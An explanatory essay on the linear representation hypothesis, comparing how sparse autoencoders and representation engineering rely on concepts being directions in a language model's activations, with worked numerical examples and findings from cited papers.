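# Do sparse dictionaries and representation engineering both depend on concepts being linear directions?

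## What does it mean for a network to store a concept as a direction?

Interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a neural network's behaviour from the numbers it computes on the way to an output. Much of it relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the claim that a network encodes concepts ("this text is in French", "this statement is false") as directions in a high-dimensional space. Two research programmes rely on that claim. Researchers in the first use a tool called a sparse dictionary to break a network's internal state into a very large number of small parts. Those in the second, representation engineering, choose a concept first, look for it in the internal state as a whole, and often try to change it there.

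### Activations and directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or fragments of words) and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vector passes through a stack of layers, each of which computes an update, partly from other tokens in the sequence, and adds it to the vector. Lee, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality*, write this step as z_new = z_old + T(z_old), where T is the layer. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the vector into a probability for every token that could come next.

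An activation is the list of numbers for one token at one layer. In current models, it often has more than a thousand entries (Braun, 2025, *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*). The list can be treated as an arrow in a space with one dimension per entry. Like an arrow on paper, an activation has a length and a direction, and two activations add tip to tail.

A direction is a fixed arrow of length one in the same space. The dot product measures how far an activation extends along it, and is found by multiplying the matching entries and adding up the results. For the direction v = (0.6, 0.8) and the activation x = (2, 1), this gives 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, so x extends two units along v. An activation at right angles to v gives zero, and one that points the opposite way gives a negative number. Braun uses the dot product to split any activation into two pieces,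 x = αv + x⊥, where α is the dot product and x⊥ is the part at right angles to v. If v is the direction for positive sentiment, then ideally α is how positive the text is, and changing α alone changes the sentiment and nothing else.

A network layer consists largely of matrix multiplications, which take the dot product of the activation vector with each row of a matrix. The next layer can therefore read a concept stored as a direction in a single step. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) gives this as one reason to expect networks to favour this format.

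### The two programmes

The bottom-up programme belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer networks from their smallest components. Single neurons are poor units for this work. Elhage and colleagues report that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to clean features (properties of the input that the network encodes), and that many respond to several unrelated ones. Researchers therefore look for directions that need not line up with neurons. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small second network that learns to rebuild each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large dictionary of directions. Researchers find out what the entries stand for only afterwards. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) mentions a dictionary of 13 million features that had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while the company's model Claude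 also contained information about small coffee shops in the city.

In representation engineering, the researcher starts with a concept, such as truthfulness, and collects examples that differ in it. Zou and colleagues described this as a top-down approach in 2023, according to Braun, who also calls it "activation engineering." *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a post by the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a simple method in which the researcher averages the activations for several true statements and subtracts the average for similar but false ones. The difference can serve as a steering vector, which researchers add to the activations during a run to strengthen or weaken the concept in the output. To read a concept rather than change it, they train a probe, a simple classifier that takes the activation as its input. Researchers can steer or probe without knowing what else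 the activation contains.

### The hypothesis and its four parts

Under the linear representation hypothesis, an activation is a sum of feature directions, each multiplied by the strength of its feature:

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + a₃v₃ + …

Here vᵢ is the direction for feature i, and aᵢ is how strongly that feature is present. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) calls this "a weighted sum of associated vectors". For a cheerful French sentence about a cat, the sum might be 3 × French + 2 × cheerful + 1 × cat, with nearly every other strength at zero. The features can be very complicated functions of the text. Elhage and colleagues stress that only the step from features to activation has to be linear.

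The formula is short, but it contains four assumptions that can fail separately:

1. One direction per concept. A single vector vᵢ, and so a single number aᵢ, covers everything the activation holds about concept i.
2. Addition. When two concepts are present together, the activation contains the sum of their arrows, and neither concept alters what the other contributes.
3. Strength as length. Twice as much of a concept means an arrow twice as long with the same heading.
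4. Fixed meaning. The direction vᵢ stands for the same concept whatever the surrounding text.

Anthropic calls addition "Composition as Addition" and strength as length "Intensity as Scaling". Fixed meaning is easier to overlook because the formula shows it only by letting the strengths, but not the directions, vary with the input. Lee and colleagues make it explicit by requiring one constant matrix of directions for all inputs. Braun calls the same property universality and illustrates it with word pairs. The step from "actress" to "actor" should point the same way as the step from "woman" to "man", or from "Frau" to "Mann", though it may be shorter.

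Braun also lists an idealised property, that the directions for different concepts are at right angles, so that changing one does not change the others. The sum does not need this property, and networks with more concepts than dimensions cannot have it.

The hypothesis is empty unless we limit the size of the dictionary of directions and specify what counts as a feature. With unlimited entries, as Lee and colleagues point out, every input could have its own direction and the formula would hold trivially. (The dictionaries they cite have 16 times as many entries as dimensions for the small model GPT-2, and 8 to 28 times for a version of Google's Gemma.) Elhage and colleagues concede that whether a representation is linear depends on what counts as a feature. Suppose a model stores the time of day as a point on a circle. If "time of day" is one feature, the circle violates the assumption of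 one direction per concept. If the horizontal and vertical positions on the circle count as two features, the sum still works, though nobody would have named those features. So any apparent counterexample depends on a choice of concepts that can be disputed.

### Weak and strong versions

The weak version of the hypothesis is that networks encode some features approximately as directions. The strong version is that they encode all features, or the vast majority, this way. Braun judges the strong version "almost certainly false" for current types of language models, and Lee and colleagues describe it as widely disproved.

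Those two verdicts are about slightly different claims. Lee and colleagues define the strong version as covering all features, so a single solid counterexample refutes it. Braun's wording allows exceptions, so testing it requires an estimate of how many features there are and what fraction of them are exceptions. The total number of features is very uncertain. Anthropic inferred from the coffee shops that its 13-million-feature dictionary was at least 100 times too small.

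### Four meanings of "linear"

People who agree on the data can still disagree about whether a representation is linear, because the word covers at least four properties:

- A concept is linearly readable if the dot product with some fixed vector recovers its value.
- It is linearly editable if adding some fixed vector changes that concept in the output and leaves the rest alone.
- It lies in a linear subspace if all its values sit inside one fixed flat region, such as a plane through the origin.
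- It is one-dimensional if a single line is enough.

The clock face from before is two-dimensional. The dot product with the midnight-to-noon direction is zero at both six in the morning and six in the evening, so it cannot be used to distinguish them.

A probe that reads a concept perfectly can still make a bad steering vector. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate linear representation (the activation is a sum of feature vectors) from linear accessibility (a dot product recovers each feature's strength), and show that the first does not guarantee the second. Even where both hold, the vector that writes a feature may differ from the vector that reads it. For example, two features in a plane might be written along (1, 0) for "cat" and (0.6, 0.8) for "happy". These vectors aren't perpendicular, so a dot product with the cat vector picks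 up happiness too. The vector (1, −0.75) reads "cat" cleanly, because its dot product is 1 with the cat vector and 0 with the happy vector. Likewise, (0, 1.25) reads "happy" cleanly. But adding the clean cat reader to an activation to increase "cat" would also lower the happy reading by about 0.94.

A theoretical result unites some of these meanings. The talk *What (and Why) is a Linear Representation?* starts from three that developed separately and have no obvious connection: parallel differences between word vectors ("king" minus "queen" alongside "man" minus "woman"), concepts that a logistic probe can predict, and steering vectors. The talk argues that they coincide when the model uses softmax to turn its final vector into probabilities and the dot product is redefined so that concepts that can vary independently are at right angles. The ordinary dot product generally lacks that property.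 The argument also concerns the model's output end, whereas researchers usually probe and steer at earlier layers, so it gives only limited support to that work.

The other confusion, between linear and one-dimensional, began with the hypothesis's own advocates. In *Circuits Updates*, a set of informal notes, Chris Olah writes that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* conflated the two. He now uses "linear" to mean only that features can be added and scaled. A circular feature can be linear in this sense: each point on the circle defines a ray from the origin, moving outward along the ray makes the feature more intense, and the feature can be added to others just as a one-dimensional feature can. Olah considers addition and scaling more fundamental than one-dimensionality. If some features turn out to be multidimensional, he expects most mechanistic interpretability to adapt with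 little change, but if addition and scaling fail, "it's back to the drawing board". Goodfire uses the narrower definition, in which each concept has one direction and magnitude represents intensity, and notes that other definitions allow curved shapes. A circular feature is therefore evidence against linearity in Goodfire's sense, but may not be in Olah's.

### Superposition

Models presumably need far more concepts than they have dimensions. Under the superposition hypothesis, they store the extra concepts along directions that are nearly at right angles to one another, which works only if few of the concepts are active at once.

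The smallest interesting case is three features in a plane, represented by unit vectors 120 degrees apart, v₁ = (1, 0), v₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and v₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of any two is −0.5. When only the first feature is active, at strength 1, the activation is v₁, which reads as 1 along v₁ and as −0.5 along each of the others. Those two false readings are called interference. They do no harm if strengths are never negative, because the network can then discard negative readings with ReLU, a common activation function that replaces every negative number with zero.

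| Active features | Readings along v₁, v₂, v₃ | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| First at 1 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 1, 0, 0 |
| First and second at 1 | 0.5, 0.5, −1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0 |
| First at 1, second at 0.4 | 0.8, −0.1, −0.7 | 0.8, 0, 0 |
| All three at 1 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A single active feature is recovered perfectly. Two equally active features are recovered at half strength, a weak feature is lost when a strong one is also active, and three equally active features cancel, leaving no activation. These errors are more common when features are often active together. If each feature is active on 5% of inputs, independently of the others, then about one in twenty of the inputs with any active feature has more than one. If each is active on 50% of inputs, more than half do.

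Elhage and colleagues found that small networks make this trade on their own. They trained a toy model to compress five features into two dimensions and recover them through a ReLU. When the features were always active, the model kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the five features were equally important and each was active 5% of the time, the model arranged all of them as a regular pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than dimensions. The researchers thought it very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

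High-dimensional spaces can hold many more nearly orthogonal directions than a plane can. Suppose k features are active at once and every dot product should be right to within some error ε. This holds if no two directions overlap by more than ε/k, since k overlaps of that size add up to at most ε. Among m random directions in d dimensions, the largest overlap is roughly √(log m / d). Setting this equal to ε/k gives d ≈ k² log m / ε². The number of dimensions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of features, so a modest increase in dimensions makes room for many more features, while doubling the number active at once requires about four times as many dimensions.

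Garg and colleagues prove that no other arrangement does much better, even with separate vectors for reading and writing. If the network can decode nonlinearly, the requirement falls to about k log(m/k), which is linear in k. Adding a bias and an activation function to each probe does not achieve this reduction, so the benefit ReLU provides in the triangle does not scale up. But their guarantee has to hold for every possible combination of k features, and a network that still works with occasional misreadings might fit more.

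## Where do sparse dictionaries and representation engineering rely on directions?

Under superposition, an activation is a sum of vectors along many directions that are not all orthogonal, and researchers can observe only the sum. They train a sparse autoencoder on many activations to try to recover the whole set of directions. Representation engineering needs only one direction at a time, which researchers estimate from examples they have chosen.

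Neither method tests the linear representation hypothesis. Training produces a dictionary from any collection of vectors, including random ones, and any two groups of vectors have a difference in means. The hypothesis matters once someone claims that a dictionary entry or a difference vector represents a concept, and different steps of each method rely on different parts of it.

### Inside a sparse autoencoder

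In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) assume that activations are sparse sums of feature directions. They want a dictionary with a close match for each direction. To build one, researchers run a language model with frozen weights over a large body of text and save the activations at one layer.

Preparing the data can affect the assumption that length represents a concept's strength. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) took activations from about five-sixths of the way through GPT-4 and rescaled each one to length one. Two activations that point the same way but differ in length then become the same input. The dictionary receives only the relative strengths of the concepts, so the assumption holds in a reduced sense.

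The encoder comes next:

z = ReLU(Wx + b)

Each row of the encoder's matrix W is a direction. To compute the value of one latent (a single unit of the autoencoder), the encoder takes the dot product of the activation x with one row, adds a learned bias b, and replaces a negative result with zero. This step requires one direction per concept, at least for reading the concept from the activation, because each latent gets a single dot product. It also requires each direction to represent the same concept for every input, because W and b don't change between inputs. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) adds that the directions must be nearly at right angles for such a projection to recover the concepts.

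Cunningham and colleagues used the same matrix for reading and writing because they expected the direction that detects a feature to match the one that defines it. Gao and colleagues started with matching matrices but trained them separately, so the reading and writing vectors can differ, as described earlier. Because of the ReLU, a latent can never be negative. If a model stores happy and sad as opposite ends of one line, the dictionary therefore needs two latents, whereas a single steering vector can cover both ends by changing sign.

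A dictionary with more entries than dimensions can rebuild the same activation in infinitely many ways, so training needs a rule that keeps most latents at zero. The early method adds an L1 penalty proportional to the sum of the latents' values. Gao and colleagues replaced it with TopK, which keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. Some passages presumably involve more concepts than others, so *BatchTopK Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) keeps the n × k largest values across a batch of n activations, however many come from each one. After training, a fixed threshold replaces the ranking. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) still uses a ReLU encoder, BatchTopK and a linear decoder.

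Sparsity comes from the superposition hypothesis rather than from the four parts, but these rules for enforcing it rely on strength being length. The L1 penalty and TopK both use a latent's value to measure its importance, so a faint concept is among the first to be removed, even if it has a large effect on the output. The L1 penalty also biases every strength downwards. For a single concept of true strength a, training minimises (a − z)² + λz, where z is the latent's value and λ is the weight of the penalty. The minimum is at z = a − λ/2, so every active latent is too small by the same amount, which is a larger proportional error for weak concepts.

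A sparse autoencoder can learn a poor dictionary even when the data are linear by construction, if it keeps the wrong number of latents per input. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports an experiment by Chen and colleagues on synthetic data with 128 known features. TopK recovered 98.4% of them when it kept 20 latents per input, and 23.4% when it kept 50. A poor dictionary is therefore weak evidence against the hypothesis that concepts are linear directions.

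The decoder then rebuilds the activation:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + … + c

Here dᵢ is the atom of latent i, the direction that it adds to the reconstruction, and c is a constant vector. The equation includes all four parts of the assumption: each latent has one atom, the atoms' contributions add up, a larger latent value increases the length of a contribution without changing its direction, and the atoms are the same for every input. Lee and colleagues associate the linear representation hypothesis with this equation and the superposition hypothesis with the condition that there are more latents than dimensions.

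A sparse dictionary can drop the encoder's linear requirement and keep the decoder's. *From Flat to Hierarchical* describes an autoencoder based on matching pursuit, an older algorithm that picks the atom with the largest dot product, subtracts its contribution, and repeats the search on what is left. Because later choices depend on earlier ones, a concept need not be readable by one fixed dot product with x. The reconstruction is still a weighted sum of fixed atoms.

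Training adjusts both matrices to minimise a loss, which in the L1 version is

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + z₃ + …)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and TopK needs only this term. Cunningham and colleagues had to fix the length of the atoms, since otherwise training could lower the penalty by making the atoms longer and the latents smaller. Nothing in the loss refers to concepts. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide autoencoder with one active latent per input could reconstruct everything perfectly by spreading its atoms densely over the space, and would have no structure worth studying. The hypothesis itself becomes empty in the same way if the dictionary has no size limit.

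In practice the reconstruction is imperfect, and how large the error appears depends heavily on the measure. Gao and colleagues trained an autoencoder with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations from 40 billion tokens. One common measure starts from how much GPT-4's prediction loss rises when the activations are replaced with zeros. Using the reconstructions instead avoided 98.2% of that rise. But the resulting loss only matched that of a model trained with 10% of GPT-4's compute. Their fits of error against autoencoder size also improved when they included an error that no increase in size would remove, and they suggested that the activations might contain other kinds of structure, or unstructured noise. Curved features are one possible source of the error, but the loss alone cannot distinguish them from missing atoms or a poor encoder.

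### Labels for the latents

A latent has no label after training, so Cunningham and colleagues generated labels automatically. They gave a language model texts on which the latent was active, had it write a description, and then had it use that description to predict the latent's value on other texts. The interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and actual values. For the first five latents in one dictionary, the scores ranged from −0.11 ("actions performed by a subject or object") to 0.57 (the number 5, with weaker activity on personal names).

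Sparse dictionaries rely most on each direction having a fixed meaning, because a label based on a few dozen passages is applied to every text in which the latent is active. Some findings also challenge the assumption that each concept has one direction. Cunningham and colleagues found a latent that was active almost only on apostrophes, but not on all of them. Other latents covered the apostrophes in "we'll" and in "don't". Researchers call this splitting. A related problem is absorption, in which a specialised latent also represents a broader property, and the latent for that property stays at zero. As Lamsiyah and colleagues note, an inactive latent therefore doesn't prove that the information is absent.

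Labels also tend to be too broad. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that was active at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", but an explanation covering every use of "stop" still scored well. The test therefore has to include near misses. Lamsiyah and colleagues consider a label weakly supported if it rests only on selected activating examples, and better supported if it also distinguishes the latent from similar ones on difficult counterexamples. They cite experiments by Heap and colleagues in which autoencoders trained on randomised language models had average scores similar to those of autoencoders trained on ordinary models in several settings, so a good average score need not reflect anything the model has learned.

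Researchers can also interpret a latent by intervening along its atom, a method that *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) lists alongside searching for activating texts. Lamsiyah and colleagues give one form of this edit, x′ = x + D(z′ − z), where the columns of D are the atoms. It preserves the part of the activation x that the dictionary does not reconstruct. If only latent i changes, by an amount m, the result is x + mdᵢ, which is the same as adding a steering vector. A researcher who steers with a sparse autoencoder therefore relies on linearity at that step, just as a representation engineer does.

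### Inside representation engineering

Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) named the programme in *Representation Engineering*. They argue that representations deserve study at their own level, just as biology is studied alongside chemistry, without first explaining every underlying mechanism. Their basic procedure is to design examples, record the activations, and fit a linear model. They could have fitted a nonlinear model, so the directions in their results come partly from that choice.

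Bartoszcze, Munshi and colleagues (2025), in *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models*, describe all of representation engineering as built on the linear representation hypothesis. They argue that if the model did not encode properties such as sentiment in roughly linear form, adding and projecting vectors could change other properties unpredictably. They also find much stronger support for the weak version of the hypothesis, that some concepts are linear, than for the strong version, that all are. The weak version can be enough if the concept in question is linear.

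For a concept such as truthfulness, Zou and colleagues put each example into a template that asks the model to consider the amount of truthfulness in a passage, and record the activation at the last token. For a behaviour such as honesty, they run the same text after two instructions, one to pretend to be an honest person and the other a dishonest one. Between 5 and 128 examples are usually enough.

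The simplest way to get a vector from such data is the difference in means:

v = (mean activation with the concept) − (mean activation without it)

*In-Distribution Steering* (Vogels, Wong and colleagues, 2025) calls this the most widely used method. It assumes that each activation is the concept's vector plus a contribution from everything else in the text. If that contribution has the same average in both groups, subtracting one group's average activation from the other's cancels it and leaves the concept's vector. If the concept's vector instead changes with the rest of the text, the result is an average of several different vectors and may match none of them.

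Zou and colleagues mostly used another method, principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. They took the difference between the activations in each pair of examples, rescaled it to length one, and kept the first component of these differences as the "reading vector". Rescaling discards the size of each difference. Keeping only the first component imposes one direction per concept, because variation in any second direction is dropped. With few examples, the first component can also pick up a superficial feature that the examples happen to share, which is how Zou and colleagues explain a small fraction of poor runs.

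To measure the concept in a new text, researchers take the dot product of the text's activation with v. Deciding only whether the concept is present doesn't require the full assumption, because a threshold just has to separate the dot products for texts with the concept from those for texts without it. The dot products don't have to be proportional to the concept's strength.

The reading must keep its meaning on texts unlike the examples, and whether it does can depend on the token at which researchers take it. Zou and colleagues fitted directions on neutral prompts and tested them on prompts in which the user suggested an answer. On a task about the happiness of a scenario, with the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat, accuracy fell from 79.2% to 67.8% at the last token, but only from 76.5% to 74.6% at the token for "happiness".

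To control the concept, they change the activation x in one of two main ways:

- They add or subtract a multiple of the vector, x′ = x + mv.
- They project the vector out, x′ = x − (x · v / ‖v‖²)v, which sets the reading along v to zero.

Adding mv to an activation requires that concepts combine by addition and that v have a fixed meaning, because the same vector has to produce the same change whatever else the activation contains. Projecting out v depends more strictly on each concept having a single direction, because the edit leaves behind any part of the concept that lies off the line of v.

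Zou and colleagues write that a reading vector pushes the same way regardless of the input, and that this may make it less effective. Their alternative, the contrast vector, comes from running each new input under two opposite prompts and subtracting the activations. It performed much better but requires extra computation for every input. Because the vector can differ from one text to the next, it also removes most of the need for a direction to have a fixed meaning. They also fine-tuned small added weight matrices using such vectors as targets, which replaces the fixed vector with a learned change to the model. Representation engineering is therefore less tied to fixed directions than its most common tool, the fixed vector, suggests.

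### How far a steering vector can go

Strength as length implies that doubling m doubles the change in the concept. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) propose a model in which steering adds an amount proportional to m to the concept's log-odds (the logarithm of its probability divided by the probability of its absence), whatever the prompt. If a behaviour starts at a probability of 2% and each unit of steering adds 2 to the log-odds, the probability rises to about 13%, 53%, 89% and 98% over four units, so equal steps along the vector change the probability by very unequal amounts. The model's predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the behaviour of Llama-3.1-8B on held-out data from five persona datasets, so strength as length does well in this test when the change is measured in log-odds.

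It can't hold for every m. Vogels and colleagues note that too large a multiple can push an activation outside the natural range of the target behaviour and make the generated text collapse. For each token, their method chooses the largest multiple that keeps the steered activation within a boundary around the target examples, set to include 95% of them. Across seven datasets, the method averaged 0.70 on their steering score for the smallest Gemma-2 model, against 0.43 for the better of two fixed multiples. On Llama-3.1-8B, it averaged 0.29 against 0.22. The method also skips layers where the vector separates the examples poorly, which may account for some of the gain.

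Successful steering does not show that the model itself stores the concept along v. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. One component of an activation tracks a concept but does not affect the output, and another can affect the output but is normally inactive. A direction that combines the two can track the concept correctly, and editing the activation along it changes the answer through a pathway the model was not using.

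### One example, both methods

Suppose a layer has only two dimensions. Two texts with a concept produce the activations (3, 1) and (2, 2), and two texts without it produce (1, 1) and (0, 2). The group means are (2.5, 1.5) and (0.5, 1.5), so the difference in means is (2, 0), and the concept's direction is the first axis. The midpoint between the means on that axis is 1.5. A threshold there classifies all four texts correctly, because the texts with the concept have values of 3 and 2 on the axis and the texts without it have values of 1 and 0.

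Steering also works perfectly. Adding (2, 0) to (1, 1) gives (3, 1), and adding it to (0, 2) gives (2, 2), so each edited activation matches a real one from the other group. Adding twice the vector to (1, 1) gives (5, 1), which lies beyond every example, so we can't tell from the four activations what the model does there. Projection lowers the reading too far. It turns (3, 1) into (0, 1), which has a reading of 0, while texts without the concept average 0.5.

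PCA finds the same axis if we first reverse the sign of every other difference, as Zou and colleagues do for behaviours such as honesty. Both pairs differ by (2, 0), or (1, 0) after rescaling. Standard PCA subtracts the average of its inputs, which would leave only zeros here. Reversing one sign gives (1, 0) and (−1, 0), whose average is already zero, so the subtraction changes nothing and PCA finds the first axis as the main direction.

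A different direction, (1, 1), is best for reading the concept. Within each group, the two texts differ by (−1, 1), which could be an unrelated property such as formality. The dot product with (1, 1) is unaffected by that property, so it is 4 for both texts with the concept and 2 for both without it. But steering with (1, 1) adds the unrelated property along with the concept, turning the activation (1, 1) into (2, 2).

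A sparse autoencoder with the atoms (1, 0) and (0, 1) and no biases can reconstruct (3, 1) exactly, using latents of 3 and 1. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.5, this exact code has a loss of 0.5 × 4 = 2. The shrunken code (2.75, 0.75) has a lower loss of 1.875, made up of a squared reconstruction error of 0.125 and a penalty of 1.75. Under TopK with k = 1, the second latent becomes zero and the reconstruction is (3, 0).

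A bias of −1.5 on the first latent makes it active for (3, 1) and (2, 2) and inactive for the other two activations, just like the threshold on the difference in means. But the bias also reduces the latent's value for (3, 1) from the true strength of 3 to 1.5. The JumpReLU activation function avoids this by outputting the full value above a threshold and zero below it.

Training might not produce those atoms. The atoms (0.95, 0.32) and (0, 1) can also rebuild all four activations exactly, though the first points along (3, 1) instead of the concept's own direction. The latents for the four activations add up to about 10.3 with this dictionary and 12 with the axes, so the L1 penalty is lower with the tilted atom. The example is unfavourable to sparse dictionaries because three of the four activations need both axes. If most activations contained one concept at a time, they would lie along the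 true directions, and the penalty would be lower with atoms in those directions.

The tilted atoms also show why overlap is a problem for the encoder. If the encoder uses the atoms as its rows, the input (3, 1) produces activations of 3.16 and 1, and the reconstruction is (3, 2). Changing the second latent's row to (−1/3, 1) corrects its activation to zero. Matching pursuit also leaves the second latent at zero, because the first atom accounts for the whole input. With more atoms than dimensions, no choice of rows can cancel every overlap.

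### How much of the assumption each programme needs

In the example, one atom and one steering vector rely on almost the same assumption, that a concept is a linear direction. The two programmes differ in how many concepts they assume this for, and over how many texts. A dictionary needs the assumption to hold for everything it is meant to decompose. The largest autoencoder that Gao and colleagues trained had 16 million latents, of which 7% were dead (never active over 10 million tokens). Each of the others is a candidate concept that has to combine with the rest across any text the model might process. A steering vector needs the assumption for one contrast, on inputs close to the data that produced it.

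For a single known contrast, the dictionary can be an unnecessary step. Lamsiyah and colleagues report a benchmark in which researchers steered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct toward a chosen output language. Steering with the difference in means of the raw activations scored 84.5, compared with 42.3 for the difference in means of sparse autoencoder latents. The two methods acted at different layers, so the dictionary may not explain the whole gap. The raw method also works only for a concept someone has already thought to look for.

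The table separates reading from steering because a yes-or-no reading requires the fewest assumptions. Which programme loses more when an assumption fails is a separate question that depends on how common each kind of failure is.

| | Sparse autoencoder | Reading with a vector | Steering with a fixed vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| One direction per concept | Needed for every latent with a label | One direction must separate the two groups | Needed along the vector, and strictly so for projecting out |
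| Addition | Needed among all concepts active together | The rest of the text must average out across the examples | Needed between the vector and the rest of the activation |
| Strength as length | Needed, because each latent's value is its concept's strength | Not needed for a yes-or-no answer | Needed over the range of multiples in use |
| Fixed meaning | Needed wherever the label is supposed to apply | Needed on texts similar to the examples | Needed on texts similar to the examples, but not for contrast vectors |
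| Number of concepts | Thousands to millions | One contrast | One contrast |
| Range of inputs | All text that the dictionary claims to cover | Near the examples, often 5 to 128 of them | Near the examples, and within a limited distance along the vector |

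## What is the evidence that concepts are directions?

Researchers have found directions for many concepts. The survey *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) lists place, time and truth among them. Such a list covers only concepts that someone has tested. But if directions result from how language models are built and trained, we should expect them for untested concepts too, so the theoretical arguments for this matter as much as the list.

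### Directions at the output

Park, Choe and Veitch (2024), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, start from the last step of a language model. As *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates their set-up, the model turns a text x into a vector λ(x) and has a vector γ(y) for each token y. The softmax makes the probability of y proportional to exp(λ(x) · γ(y)). If we divide the probabilities of two tokens and take the logarithm, we get

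log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ(x) · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

The right-hand side is a dot product with a fixed vector, so the log-odds of "queen" over "king" are linearly readable at the last layer by construction. Adding a positive multiple of the difference vector to λ(x) raises those log-odds. If γ(woman) − γ(man) points the same way, the same direction works for both pairs and can reasonably be called gender. However, the softmax does not guarantee that the two differences are parallel.

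It does not determine angles either. Suppose λ(x) is (2, 1) and the token differences for two concepts are (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are at right angles. The log-odds are 3 and 1. Now double the second coordinate of every λ and halve the second coordinate of every γ. The text vector becomes (2, 2) and the differences become (1, 0.5) and (1, −0.5). The log-odds are still 3 and 1, but the angle between the concepts is now about 53 degrees. Parallel differences remain parallel under this change, so it is safer to look for parallelism than for right angles. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

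### Why the differences might be parallel

*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons to expect parallel differences. In its mathematical model, a text determines some yes-or-no concepts but not others, and the next token determines all of them. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" determines royalty but not gender, so the next token may be "king" or "queen".

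The first reason applies to texts that leave gender open. Suppose the model has learned that the odds of female against male are the same in all of these texts, whatever else is true. Then each text vector has the same dot product with γ(queen) − γ(king) as with γ(woman) − γ(man). Subtracting one difference from the other therefore gives a vector at right angles to all of these text vectors, so the two differences are identical within the space that the text vectors span. The condition holds if concepts are statistically independent, but Jiang and colleagues concede that it is too strict for real language.

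The second reason comes from gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts a network's weights in small steps to reduce its errors. If the text has already settled gender, one token in each pair should have a probability close to zero, which requires very large log-odds and so very long vectors. As a token difference grows, gradient descent turns it towards the direction that best separates "female" texts from "male" ones, which is the same for every pair. Jiang and colleagues prove that the cosine between any two differences approaches 1, the value for parallel vectors, but only for a simplified part of the training problem with a single concept and fixed text vectors. A second theorem shows that if the text vectors can change too, they line up with the token differences, provided all the vectors start at right angles to each other and with equal length.

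In simulations by Jiang and colleagues with three to seven concepts, and as many dimensions as concepts, the average cosine between token differences for the same concept was between 0.97 and 1.00. In LLaMA-2-7B, they compared the average difference between French and Spanish versions of the same sentences with token differences for 27 concepts. Related concepts aligned better than unrelated ones, but the cosines were much lower than in the simulations. Jiang and colleagues suggest that abstract concepts may not lie in a one-dimensional space, even though their paper is about why concepts are linear.

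Every concept in their mathematical model is binary, which settles part of the question in advance because a concept with two values has only one difference to represent. The days of the week would have to be split into several binary concepts, so the theorems don't cover whether the days have seven separate directions or lie on a circle.

### A direction for truth

Truth needs a different explanation because it is not a choice between two tokens. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) propose in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* that it becomes linear because true statements tend to occur near other true statements, and false ones near false ones. A model that detects one false statement can then better predict the next. In a collection of 2,913 news articles, 2.1% of event mentions were labeled "certain-false", and two mentions from the same article both had this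 label about twice as often as expected by chance. The label marks events that the text presents as not having happened, so it is only a rough proxy for false statements.

The researchers trained small transformers (the architecture behind current language models) on sequences of two subjects, each followed by an attribute. Both attributes were correct in a fraction ρ of the sequences and random in the rest. If there are many possible attributes, knowing whether a sequence is correct or random reduces prediction error on the last token by 1 bit when ρ is 0.5, but by only about 0.08 bits when ρ is 0.99. Even when ρ was 0.99, a one-layer model learned to separate the two kinds of sequence linearly. It memorised the facts within 1,000 training batches, and the linear separation appeared abruptly after about 7,500.

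The separation between true and false statements starts as a difference in the length of their activations. The layer adds the attribute it has memorised for the subject and subtracts the one in the text. These largely cancel if they match, and otherwise leave a remainder that depends on the particular fact. In a simplified example, true statements have the activation (1, 0) and false ones have either (1, 1) or (1, −1). No straight line separates true from false, because the true point is midway between the false ones. The network then applies layer normalisation, which rescales each activation to a fixed length. At length one, the false statements become (0.71, 0.71) and (0.71, −0.71) while the true ones stay at (1, 0), so a threshold of 0.85 on the first axis separates them.

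Ravfogel and colleagues prove that their one-layer model has no linear separator without normalisation. In the networks they trained, a linear classifier applied before normalisation did no better than always guessing the more common answer. A linear probe can therefore fail to detect information at one point in a network but detect it easily at the next. They consider this one possible mechanism and probably not the only one.

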